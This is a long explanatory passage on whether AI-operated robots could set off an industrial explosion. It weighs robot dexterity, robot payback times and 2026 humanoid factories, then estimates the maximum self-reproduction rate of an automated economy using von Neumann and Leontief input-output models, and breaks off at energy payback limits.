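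Binder thinks the machinery is good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think. Engineers had to program every motion in advance, which was too expensive for work that varied much. The alternative was for a person to operate the machine. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines for underwater construction and surgery. But a machine that needs a full-time operator saves no labour, so employers used such machines mostly where a person could not go. If AI operated them, they would be worth using almost everywhere.

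Hands are the obvious weak point of robots. Binder replies that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers operated by a cable and no sense of touch. Engineers could also redesign the work to require less dexterity, for example by mounting a drill on a robot arm instead of giving the robot fingers to hold it.

Rodney Brooks makes the opposing case in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and now builds wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money. Companies such as Figure and Tesla have trained humanoids on video of people doing tasks, hoping that enough video will produce dexterity as enough text produced fluent language. Brooks thinks video leaves out most of what matters because it doesn't record touch or force. The hairless skin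 of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip, and people also feel forces through their muscles and tendons.

Two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University show how much people rely on touch. In the first, a person takes seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. In the second, the same person, with anaesthetised fingertips, fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

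Training data for touch is also scarce. Developers could train speech and image recognition on vast archives because engineers had spent decades working out how to record sound and pictures while keeping the information people need. Nobody has done the same for touch, so there is no archive of what it feels like to push a connector into place or start a nut on a thread. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work either. Most robot hands are still two parallel jaws or suction cups. He expects it to take more than ten years for anyone to profit from humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

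Both could be right, because Brooks is predicting what current training methods will achieve and Binder is asking what would follow from a much more capable AI. The match videos give each of them some support. Losing touch in the fingertips made the task much slower, but the person still lit the match, and a machine whose labour is cheap can afford to be slow. (The person did keep every other sense, including feeling in the rest of the hand.)

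Binder's argument is strongest for tasks that a person could do through a remote-controlled machine, because controlling the machine is a remote job. But the roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, guesses that people who control today's robots to produce training data are accurate only to within 1 to 3 centimetres, with little control of individual fingers and no sense of touch. An AI might operate the same equipment better than a person can, but skill at remote jobs doesn't guarantee that. Surgical robots allow much finer work, but they cost far more than a factory could pay to replace one worker.

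Results since Brooks's essay suggest that scarce data is less of a barrier to learning a single task than to learning manual work in general. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, describes a robot from the company Physical Intelligence that used a key to open a lockbox and a door, one of a set of challenges that Holson had proposed. The company collected less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of the challenges. But the robot was about five times slower than a person, success across the challenges averaged around 52 per cent, and the company did not show it opening any other locks. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims better results in a narrower setting, where humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99 per cent reliability.

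Even 99 per cent reliability may be too low for factory work. If a job has 100 steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, only 37 per cent of attempts finish without a fault. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9 per cent increases that to 90 per cent. Rivière and Denain found reliability above 99 per cent, and possibly as high as 99.9, in warehouses, where companies can design the surroundings for the robot and the task is mostly picking up and moving things. Amazon's Vulcan arm, for example, picks and stows items at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it can't handle an item.

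### How soon a robot pays for itself

Binder uses an example to show how cheap machine labour could become. Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and does the work of someone who costs $30 an hour. If it runs for all 8,760 hours of the year, it does $262,800 worth of work, so it pays for itself in about six weeks.

The price is possible but well below what full-size humanoids cost now. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree charges about $13,500 for a child-sized humanoid, and that Tesla reportedly hopes to bring the price of its full-size Optimus down to $20,000. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, earned 590 million yuan from 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). That is about 640,000 yuan each, or very roughly $90,000, though the revenue may include some services.

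The calculation also assumes that the robot works as fast as a person and never stops. Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, and used a 20-hour working day as an example of how long hours could make up for this. With the worker still at $30 an hour, the payback times are:

| Price of robot | Speed compared with a person | Hours a day | Time to pay for itself |
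|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | The same | 24 | 6 weeks |
| $30,000 | One third | 20 | 5 months |
| $30,000 | One tenth | 20 | 16 months |
| $90,000 | One third | 20 | 15 months |

Electricity, repairs and human supervision would add to these times. The robot must also last long enough to pay for itself. Elon Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus would not wear out after a month of use (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). A robot that lasted only a month would not pay for itself in any of these cases.

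The $30 is a human wage. As robots spread, they would compete with workers and with one another until an hour of their work sold for much less. At $5 an hour, the robot in the first row would take about eight months to pay for itself.

Robots would also get cheaper as production grew, but nobody knows by how much. Benjamin Todd estimated in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025) that humanoids cost about $100,000 each when companies made perhaps 10,000 a year. The cost of solar energy has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of production. Making a thousand times as many robots takes about ten doublings, which at that rate would cut the cost of each robot to around $11,000. Todd also gives a range of 5 to 40 per cent for other industries. Over ten doublings, a 5 per cent rate would cut the cost to about $60,000, and a 40 per cent rate would cut it to about $600.

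The calculation's most important omission is the cost of new factories. Forethought started with a similar estimate, in which an American manual worker earns $40,000 a year and a robot does six times as much work, because it works day and night (a factor of 3) and has the skill of the best workers (a factor of 2). The robot's work is then worth $240,000 a year, so someone who buys one for $100,000 recovers the price in five months. The world's stock of robots couldn't necessarily double in five months, because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it.

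Suppose a robot factory costs $1 billion and its owner spreads that over ten years, so each year's robots have to cover $100 million. Doubling robot production within a year would require building a second factory of the same size and paying the full $1 billion that year, which would make the factory's contribution to the cost of the robots ten times as high. New factories also take a year or two to build, and finishing one in a few weeks would cost much more, if it were possible at all.

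Allowing for both problems, Forethought raised its estimate of the doubling time from five months to between one and two years. It then lowered the estimate to about a year or less, because perhaps half the cost of a robot pays for human thinking that AI could do very cheaply. The method is rough, and Forethought gives a doubling time on the order of a year in the main text but suggests a few years at the end of the appendix.

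### Robot factories in late 2026

UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, in September 2026 and advertised it as a place where robots build robots. The humanoids there work alongside human staff, stacking and unstacking pallets, loading goods and carrying materials. Final assembly uses other equipment: robot arms, power-assisted lifting devices, driverless carts and rotating workbenches (曹, 2026, *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*). A person normally guides power-assisted devices, so people probably still do some of the assembly.

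The factory will probably not run day and night either, judging by its planned output. UBTECH says the factory can finish a robot every ten minutes and make 10,000 a year. At that pace, 10,000 robots take 1,667 hours, or about one shift a day.

The Chinese carmaker XPENG started a production line for its IRON humanoid in the same month. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports that, according to the company, more than 80 per cent of the core manufacturing processes are automated. The figure refers to the line's machinery, which XPENG designed for this one product. The company plans to use the first finished robots elsewhere, in its own shops and industrial parks, to receive customers, present cars, guide visitors, carry out inspections and handle small items. Eight of the robots greeted visitors and explained cars at the Guangzhou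 motor show in November, according to ifanr's *小鹏集团亮相2026广州车展* (2026).

Tesla makes Optimus in Fremont, California, where it used to build two of its car models, and has moved car workers and engineers onto the robot programme. It keeps most of the robots for testing, training and collecting data, according to a report by The Information summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Those that work in Tesla's factories do specific, pre-programmed tasks in supervised areas. The report also describes the robots' hands as fragile. Robot assembly depends on parts from suppliers, and the report describes suppliers that cannot maintain quality at high volume.

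The companies' targets are far above what they have delivered:

- **UBTECH** has capacity for 10,000 industrial humanoids a year at Liuzhou. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, before the factory opened. Its total humanoid sales for that period were 16,123, but most of those were smaller models.
- **XPENG** planned to start mass production by the end of 2026. TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026) now gives January 2027 for the hardware and the second quarter for an external launch, while ifanr gives the second half of 2027 for a global one.
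- **Tesla** went from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August. Its managers want more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually 20,000. Musk expects the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027.

Production figures are also a poor guide to how much work robots do. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) concluded that most humanoids can't do much useful work yet, and that customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. The autonomous robots with the clearest commercial value aren't humanoid. Besides Vulcan, they include Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes from containers. An employee has to move it into place, but it then apparently unloads boxes faster than people do.

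### Humanoids or specialised machines

In *Toward deep automation* (AI Prospects), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that humanoid robots are a poor choice for advanced manufacturing. He considers a product that takes 1,000 motions to make.

Suppose a product takes 1,000 motions to make, and a general-purpose robot takes one second per motion. Then 1,000 robots working in parallel finish one product a second. A line of 1,000 simple devices, each of which makes one motion and passes the product on, would produce just as much at the same speed. But if each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line produces ten times as much for a hundredth of the price, or 1,000 times as much per dollar. At $30,000 per robot, the robots would cost $30 million and the devices $300,000.

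The line makes sense only if someone needs enough copies of the product to keep the line busy, and somebody has to design all 1,000 devices. Drexler thinks AI will matter most in design. Computer-controlled cutting tools and 3D printers can already make one-off parts with little labour, so if AI could design machines to suit those tools, specialised equipment would become much cheaper. As an early sign of this, AI Prospects cites a Chinese company that makes a chess-playing robot arm. The company's head told the BBC that using AI in engineering had cut the arm's cost from about $40,000 to $1,000.

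Assembling a unique production machine requires flexible hands and improvisation. Drexler considers this among the hardest work to automate but also among the least important, because it is rarely needed. That may be true of today's economy, but if industry doubled every year or two, a large part of all work would be building new capacity. Drexler answers that at such volumes the production machines would be worth mass-producing too. This is convincing for machine tools but much less so for construction. Rivière and Denain note that building sites are irregular and constantly changing, and that the robots now used there mostly handle single steps such as bricklaying.

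Forethought suggests that many early robots may be humanoids, because most existing equipment suits human bodies, but expects purpose-built machines to replace them as companies redesign their factories. The systems UBTECH and XPENG have built so far look more like what Drexler describes, with specialised equipment doing much of the assembly and humanoids moving boxes or greeting customers.

### How fast robot output could grow

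Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because it starts from almost nothing and reflects little productive use. Companies made far more robot arms, about 570,000 in 2025, but that output takes eight years to double.

One way to estimate how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became very useful is to look at earlier surges in demand. American production of fighter planes, for example, grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8 a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar surge would cut the doubling time for established products such as robot arms to 10 to 16 months.

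They then looked for what would run short. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money isn't a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an American car plant can take as little as 6 months. Most components are plentiful. The main exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, so even if robot makers bought them all, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. More dexterous hands would worsen the shortage. The current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if much of the industry copied that design, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

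Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer production expands aggressively, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. These estimates assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion, without gains from AI management or help from the robots themselves. The robots' help would matter only after companies had put large numbers of capable ones to work.

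Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. That is a small workforce for such a large increase in robot production, but the robots would add little to the world's labour at first. A humanoid that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does about as much as 1.2 full-time workers, so 10 million of them would do the work of about 12 million people, while billions of people do physical work.

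In the early years, people would still do most of the building, perhaps with AI directing them. Binder expects factories might employ more people during the boom, because investors would be competing for everyone who could help build robots.

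## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

Once machines do every job involved in making more machines, growth depends on how quickly the economy's factories, mines and power stations can build copies of themselves. The economy's maximum self-reproduction rate is the fastest steady rate at which they could do this if all their output went into it.

A set of factories could reproduce as a group even if no single robot could copy itself, and Forethought thinks this is the more plausible route. A cutting machine makes a robot's gears, a mill makes the steel for the cutting machine, and a power station, which also contains steel, supplies the mill with electricity. How fast one factory can double its output is therefore a poor guide to how fast the whole group can. A robot plant might double its output in six months by buying more steel and motors, but it could not keep doing so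 unless its suppliers, and their suppliers, doubled as well.

### Von Neumann's model

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, von Neumann (1945) worked out how fast such a network can grow. He described production as a list of processes, each of which takes in fixed amounts of some goods and yields fixed amounts of others one period later. A steel mill, for example, takes in ore, coal and a furnace, and yields steel and a slightly older furnace. He counted the older furnace as a separate good, so wear needed no special treatment.

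Let *aᵢⱼ* be the amount of good *j* that process *i* uses, *bᵢⱼ* the amount it produces, and *xᵢ* the scale at which the economy runs the process. The whole economy can grow by a factor α each period if, for every good *j*,

α × Σ*ᵢ* *aᵢⱼxᵢ* ≤ Σ*ᵢ* *bᵢⱼxᵢ*.

This period's output of each good has to cover next period's larger need for it. Suppose the economy uses 100 tonnes of steel and 100 units of electricity, and produces 180 tonnes of steel and 120 units of electricity. It has enough steel to grow by a factor of 1.8 but only enough electricity to grow by a factor of 1.2, so it can grow only by 1.2. If its owners move machines from steelmaking to power generation, the factor for steel falls and the factor for electricity rises. The best mix makes the lowest of these factors as high as possible, and that factor is the maximum α.

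Von Neumann assumed that doubling all inputs doubles all outputs, that the supply of labour and natural resources can expand without limit, and that everything beyond the workers' necessities goes back into production. The economist Richard Goodwin, who reviewed the paper for Joseph Schumpeter in the late 1930s, dismissed it as totally unrealistic. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* recounts that Goodwin later considered this dismissal the greatest intellectual mistake of his career. The assumption of unlimited labour was false for an economy of human workers, but it would be much closer to the truth if factories could make the workers.

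Von Neumann also proved that in the model's equilibrium, the interest rate equals the maximum growth rate. If a process earned more than the interest rate, competition would push up the price of its inputs until the extra profit disappeared, and nobody would run a process that earned less. An economy whose stock of machines could grow by up to 60 per cent a year would therefore have an interest rate of about 60 per cent.

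A real economy would not start with the best mix of industries, but the maximum growth rate is still informative about it if it keeps growing for long enough. This follows from the turnpike theorems, which are about economies that try to reach a distant goal as efficiently as possible. They are named after the way drivers on a long journey go out of their way to join a motorway. According to *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012), a paper that applies the model to biology, the best paths essentially coincide with the path of fastest growth.

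### Leontief's tables

Von Neumann's paper contains no data, so the numbers come from input-output tables, a method the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other industry, such as how much electricity and ore go into aluminium and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. The latest detailed set covers 2017.

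Purchases are only part of what an industry needs. A car plant uses up steel, but it also needs presses and buildings that last for years. Companion tables record this equipment, and Leontief's later "dynamic" model includes both kinds of need. If nobody consumes anything, all output has one of three uses:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital required.

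In symbols, this is

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists each industry's yearly output. Table *A* gives the materials used up per unit of output, table *B* gives the capital required per unit of yearly output, and table *D* gives the capital that wears out in making each unit. The last term contains *g* because an economy growing at 50 per cent a year has to expand its capital by half every year.

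Each product has one such equation, and a computer solves them together to find the growth rate *g* and the mix of industries *x* at which every product's output exactly meets the need for it. In von Neumann's model, the computer would also have to choose between production methods, but the tables list only one per industry.

Leontief himself thought the dynamic model too rigid to describe how a real economy develops. *The Dynamic Leontief Model and the Theory of Endogenous Growth* (Kurz and Salvadori, 1998) explains that the model can't represent idle factories and that, for some patterns of demand, it gives negative outputs, which are impossible. Neither problem arises in steady growth, when every industry expands at the same rate, but the maximum rate applies only then.

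### An example with two industries

Consider an economy that makes only machines and materials, with free labour:

- To make one machine a year, the machine industry uses up 0.4 units of materials and needs 0.8 machines in its factories.
- To make one unit of materials a year, the materials industry uses up 0.2 units of its own product and needs 1.0 machine.
- Machines wear out at 10 per cent a year.

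Suppose the economy makes 1,000 machines a year, which takes 400 units of materials. The materials industry uses up a fifth of its own output, so it must make 500 units in total. At these output levels, the machine industry needs 800 machines and the materials industry needs 500, for a total of 1,300. Of the 1,000 new machines, 130 replace those that wear out and 870 are left for expansion. The growth rate is 870/1,300, or about 67 per cent a year, and the doubling time is 0.693/0.669, or about 1.04 years.

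(This is a continuous rate, so after a year output is about 95 per cent higher.)

The same answer comes from the equations. With *m* for machines and *s* for materials, they are

*s* = 0.4*m* + 0.2*s*

*m* = (0.1 + *g*) × (0.8*m* + 1.0*s*).

The first equation gives *s* = 0.5*m*. Putting this into the second gives 1 = (0.1 + *g*) × 1.3, so *g* = 1/1.3 − 0.1 = 0.669.

The economy also has to copy the 500 machines in the materials industry, which make no machines themselves, so it grows much more slowly than the machine factory alone would suggest. If materials were free and needed no machines, growth would be 1/0.8 − 0.1, or 115 per cent a year, and the economy would double in about seven months.

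Now suppose labour isn't free, and both industries need 0.1 robot per unit of yearly output. A robot takes as much to build as any other machine and wears out as fast. The machine industry then needs 900 machines and robots and the materials industry 550, or 1,450 in total. Of every 1,000 built, 145 replace worn-out ones and the other 855 add to the stock. Growth falls to 59 per cent a year and the doubling time rises to about 1.18 years. The robots slow growth only a little because they are about a tenth of the capital.

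### Estimates for the United States

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does this calculation for the whole American economy, using the 2017 tables, in which 398 of the 402 industries were usable. It assumes that machines can do every job but that technology otherwise stays the same, so a steel mill needs as much ore, power and equipment per tonne as it did in 2017.

The results depend on how many hours a week the equipment runs, since a factory that runs day and night gets more output from the same machines. Each entry below gives the growth rate per year, with the doubling time in brackets:

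| How hard plants run | Free labour | Robots and computing priced in | The same at 10 times the cost | Priced in, with depletion and build delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) | 0.45 (1.5 years) |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 (0.9 years) | 0.72 (1.0 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) | 0.55 (1.3 years) |
| Emergency: day and night, with normal stoppages | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
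| Every hour of the week, with no stoppages | 1.38 (0.5 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) | 0.95 (0.7 years) |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots could do maintenance faster than people but equipment would still have to cool and cutting tools wear out. The adjusted estimate is therefore 0.59 to 0.95 a year, or a doubling every nine to fourteen months. This estimate is based on the assumptions that mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital as now, and that new equipment takes an average of one month to come into use and new buildings take six.

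To account for labour, Binder assumed that the $30,000 robot from the payback example replaces about four full-time workers. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers, so it costs less per worker replaced than the robot. The figure of 130 is very uncertain because it depends on an estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

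The test at ten times the cost covers part of this uncertainty. Binder wrote in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. But in the study's own figures, the increase cuts growth at current operating hours by about two-fifths, from 56 to 33 per cent, and adds almost a year to the doubling time. Growth in the two-industry economy also drops, from 59 to 26 per cent, with 1.0 robot per unit of output instead of 0.1. The larger conclusion still holds, because even an economy that doubles every two years grows about ten times as fast as today's.

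In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from today's 4.7 per cent of output to 19.5 per cent, and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent. The shares of metals, vehicles and electronics would also grow greatly, while robot manufacturing and data centres would together make up only about 2 per cent. Binder warns against taking the exact shares literally, because they use current prices, which would change as the economy did. Even so, this shift means that no existing economy could start growing at the maximum rate immediately, because it would first have to build far more machine factories than anyone needs today.

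### How far to trust the numbers

American industry might be unusually good at reproducing itself, so Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Germany had the lowest rate, 0.39 a year, which means doubling every 1.8 years. Japan's rate was 0.50 and France's was 0.68. The average was 0.54, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose high rates Binder attributes to faults in the data. For example, multinational companies report profits in Ireland that they earn elsewhere, which makes Irish factories look far more productive than they are.

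The international tables have only 45 sectors, and the United States also scores 0.54 on them, compared with 0.61 on the detailed tables. Broad sectors seem to lower the estimate because they average fast-reproducing industries with slow ones. The comparison leaves out China, which isn't in the OECD but manufactures more than any OECD country.

All these estimates rely on data about capital, which are harder to collect than data about purchases. Kogelschatz remarks in *Bounds and Sensitivity of Growth Rates in an Input Output-Model with Consumption* that such data were hardly available even for Germany. By a formula reported in the same paper, if nobody consumes anything, an error in the capital table affects growth *g* times as much as an equally large error in the materials table, where *g* is the growth rate. The capital error therefore has about a thirtieth of the effect at 3 per cent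 growth but more than half at 60 per cent, so the weakest data become important in the case that Binder studied.

The US government reports capital for only about 70 broad industries. Binder gave each of the 398 detailed industries the average for its group, so the study is less detailed than the number of industries suggests. The 2017 tables also have no robot industry, so Binder assembled one from existing industries: 40 per cent machinery, 30 per cent electronics, 20 per cent motor vehicles and 10 per cent electrical equipment.

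Depreciation could be higher or lower than the study assumes. The study uses official rates, which depend on a machine's age and not on how many hours it runs. If machines wore out in proportion to their output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency intensity and 9 points lower with plants running every hour. But much official depreciation reflects machines becoming obsolete, which would not happen if technology stood still.

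Errors like these could change the doubling time by months, or perhaps a year or more, but they seem unlikely to bring growth back to 3 per cent. If both industries in the two-industry example needed twice as many machines as the tables showed, growth would fall from 67 to 28 per cent, and the economy would still double in less than two and a half years.

### How reinvestment changes the rate

The maximum rate requires people to consume nothing beyond what production needs. Binder notes that people now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Investing much more would achieve little while the workforce is fixed. Even with automated labour, the owners would have to decide how much to reinvest.

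Kurz and Salvadori give the rule for a simple economy with one product:

growth rate = reinvestment share × (output per unit of capital − wear).

The part in brackets is the maximum growth rate. If the owners reinvest half of what is left after replacing worn-out capital, growth is half as fast and each doubling takes twice as long. In the two-industry economy, they would add 435 machines a year instead of 870, so growth would fall to 33 per cent and the doubling time would rise to about 2.1 years.

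The growth rate depends on whether people take their half of the new machines before or after worn-out ones are replaced. If they took it before, 500 new machines would remain, and 130 of those would replace worn-out ones. That would leave only 370 for growth, a rate of 28 per cent a year.

Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double in about 20 months. That fits a maximum growth rate of about 0.83 a year, since 0.693/(0.5 × 0.83) is 1.67 years. With the adjusted rates of 0.59 and 0.95, reinvesting half would give doubling times of about 28 and 18 months. People would benefit as the economy expands, because in steady growth the goods they consume double as often as everything else.

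Automation would make little difference to growth if the economy reinvested only a small share of its net output. With a maximum growth rate of 0.79 a year, an economy that reinvested a quarter of its net output would double every three and a half years, but one that reinvested 5 per cent would grow at about 4 per cent a year, not much faster than the world economy does now.

Economists have a standard model of how much a society would choose to reinvest if it wanted to consume as much as possible over time. For steady growth, it gives

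growth rate = (maximum rate − ρ) / σ,

where ρ measures how much people discount the future and σ how strongly they prefer steady consumption to having little now and much more later. If σ is 1 and ρ is close to zero, people reinvest nearly everything. If σ is 2, they reinvest about half. A survey of more than 200 economists, which Binder cites, found an average σ of 1.35. With σ at 1.5 and ρ at 0.1, a maximum rate of 0.95 becomes (0.95 − 0.1)/1.5, or 0.57. Binder's illustration of this effect gives growth of 0.32 to 0.57 a year, or a doubling every 1.2 to 2.2 years.

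These are probably the least reliable numbers in the study. Economists estimated σ from people whose incomes changed by modest amounts, and nobody has seen how a society behaves when whatever it gives up this year will bring twice as much next year. People might also discount the future heavily if they feared war or another catastrophe during the transition, which would raise ρ and lower reinvestment.

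Competition, however, could raise reinvestment. Binder imagines two countries of equal size whose economies could both grow at 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything, while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second. Countries that fear their rivals and companies that want to keep their market share might therefore reinvest more than their citizens or shareholders would otherwise prefer.

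### Simpler estimates

Forethought made a cruder estimate by dividing the value that American manufacturing adds in a year by the value of its physical capital. Value added is the value of an industry's output minus what it paid for materials and services. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, and all of that value takes the form of new factories, the stock of factories could double in about a year.

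Forethought gives US manufacturing's value added in 2022 as $2.6 billion and its capital as $5.4 billion, but both figures must be in trillions. Binder puts all private equipment and structures in the United States at about $27 trillion, and manufacturing must account for more than a five-thousandth of that. The ratio of value added to capital is 0.48 a year either way.

Forethought concluded that capital would double in about two years, because 5.4/2.6 is 2.1. This is how long the existing factories would take to produce their own value if the new ones produced nothing. If new factories joined in as soon as they were finished, capital would grow at a rate of 0.48 a year and double in 0.693/0.48, or 1.4 years. But some of the output would have to replace worn-out capital. If 10 per cent wore out each year, the growth rate would fall to 0.38 and the doubling time would be 1.8 years, which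 is close to Forethought's figure.

A more serious weakness of the ratio is that it covers only manufacturing. Factories also depend on mines, power stations, roads and builders, and some of these need much more capital for each dollar of value they add. Value added also includes what workers contribute, and replacing them would require robots. Forethought made a rough allowance for labour, which it put at about half of costs, but expected round-the-clock operation to more than offset this. It then assumed that better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and arrived at an estimate of roughly a year or less. The assumed gain from management is a guess about what very capable AI could achieve in a factory, and Binder's main estimate doesn't include it.

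A similar check treats the whole economy as a single industry. Kogelschatz gives typical values of 3 per cent for growth and 90 per cent for the share of income consumed. If reinvesting the remaining 10 per cent supports growth of 3 per cent, reinvesting all income would support growth of 30 per cent, and the economy would double in about 2.3 years. This calculation assumes today's mix of industries, including shops and offices. Binder's economy grows faster partly because it concentrates on the industries that make more capital.

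These estimates all assume that output can keep rising in proportion to capital, so they are not independent evidence that an economy would grow this fast. They do show that the result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the 398-sector tables. In rich countries, a year's output is large compared with the equipment that produces it, which implies a doubling time of one or two years if labour stops being scarce.

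### Using different production methods

Keeping the methods of 2017 makes the estimate conservative, since companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers how production might change if labour were cheap and capital expensive, still assuming no new inventions.

An automated company could do without the capital that exists only because people work there, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Binder is more confident about removing this capital than about any other change. With it removed, and with the fastest building times that companies have demonstrated, the maximum rate is 0.88 a year.

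Companies would also have less reason to build things to last. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years. For almost all of that time, the machine is a negligible part of the capital stock, so companies would do better to build a cheaper one that wears out sooner. Engineers would have to work out how much cheaper for each kind of machine, and Binder is much less sure of this gain.

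The maximum rate depends heavily on production methods. A comparison with older American tables shows that, with free labour, the rate for the American economy has more than halved since 1947. For decades, manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also increased the capital needed to make each tonne of steel. Capital limits an automated economy, so if robots were cheap, a steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could be a better investment than one with five workers and a lot of machinery.

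To test this, Binder used a computer to choose the best method for each of 97 comparable products from the tables of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. This is closer to von Neumann's original problem, which allows a choice among processes. For many heavy industrial goods, the chosen method came from the oldest tables. Combined with leaner management, cheaper machines and no offices, the old methods raised growth to between 1.69 and 1.84 a year.

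Binder's central estimate after all these changes is 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. This estimate deserves less weight than the earlier figures, because a 1947 product may differ from its modern equivalent in ways that the tables don't record, and each added change depends on assumptions that nobody has tested at such speeds. The direction of the adjustment is more convincing than its size, because an economy with cheap labour would have an obvious reason to use more labour and less capital.

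### What the calculations leave out

The largest assumption is full automation. An input-output table can show how much steel a robot economy would need, but not whether robots will be able to repair a blast furnace. Binder accepts this and, like 80,000 Hours, treats the usual prediction of slow growth as a prediction that full automation won't happen.

The calculations also assume constant returns to scale, which leaves out land, since no factory can make it. The basic model also leaves out the exhaustion of good ore and the time it takes to build, though Binder's adjusted rates allow for both in a simple way. The model has no foreign trade, so every country has to make everything it needs. That is accurate for the world as a whole, but a single country that imported its machines might grow faster for a while, and one that lost access to foreign chips might grow much more slowly.

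The tables also leave out the decisions involved: somebody has to want the additional factories, pay for them, and get permission to build them. The person who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. This is fair, because a maximum rate rules out the argument that factories and machines are inherently too slow to double every year or two, but doesn't establish whether anyone will expand them that fast.

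### Physical output and GDP

Growth in these calculations means growth in physical output, such as steel, electricity and machines. The tables record this output in dollars, at one year's prices, only so that different goods can be added together. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces for final use, could grow much more slowly.

Suppose people spend 90 per cent of their money on services that people still perform, such as childcare and live music, and 10 per cent on manufactured goods. Automated factories then double the output of goods in a year, while services stay the same. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so real GDP rises by only about 10 per cent. If goods then become so cheap that they account for 1 per cent of spending, the next doubling raises GDP by only about 1 per cent, although it adds twice as many goods as the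 first.

Binder does not convert physical growth into GDP, because an industrial explosion would disrupt the prices that any conversion needs. This complicates tests of takeoff speed that use world output, such as Christiano's. Factories could double their production several times before official figures showed the economy doubling. The gap would be smaller if owners reinvested most of what they produced, because spending on new machines counts towards GDP and would then make up much of it.

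## Whether energy, minerals and chips could keep pace

An economy that doubles every year or two has to double its supply of electricity, metals and computer chips about as often. Robots could do much of the work, since power stations, mines and chip factories all take a lot of labour to build. But more labour can't increase the amount of oil in the ground, and some steps in making a chip take months however many workers are available.

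### Energy payback

It takes energy to mine the raw materials for a solar panel, refine the silicon and smelt the metal. The panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as went into making it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days.

The payback time limits how fast an economy that runs on such panels can grow. Suppose the payback time is one year and all the electricity from existing panels goes into making new ones. The existing panels then supply enough energy in a year to make an equal number of new panels. If the new ones also help as soon as they are installed, growth is continuous at a rate of 1 a year, and the number of panels doubles every eight months. In general,

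maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time.

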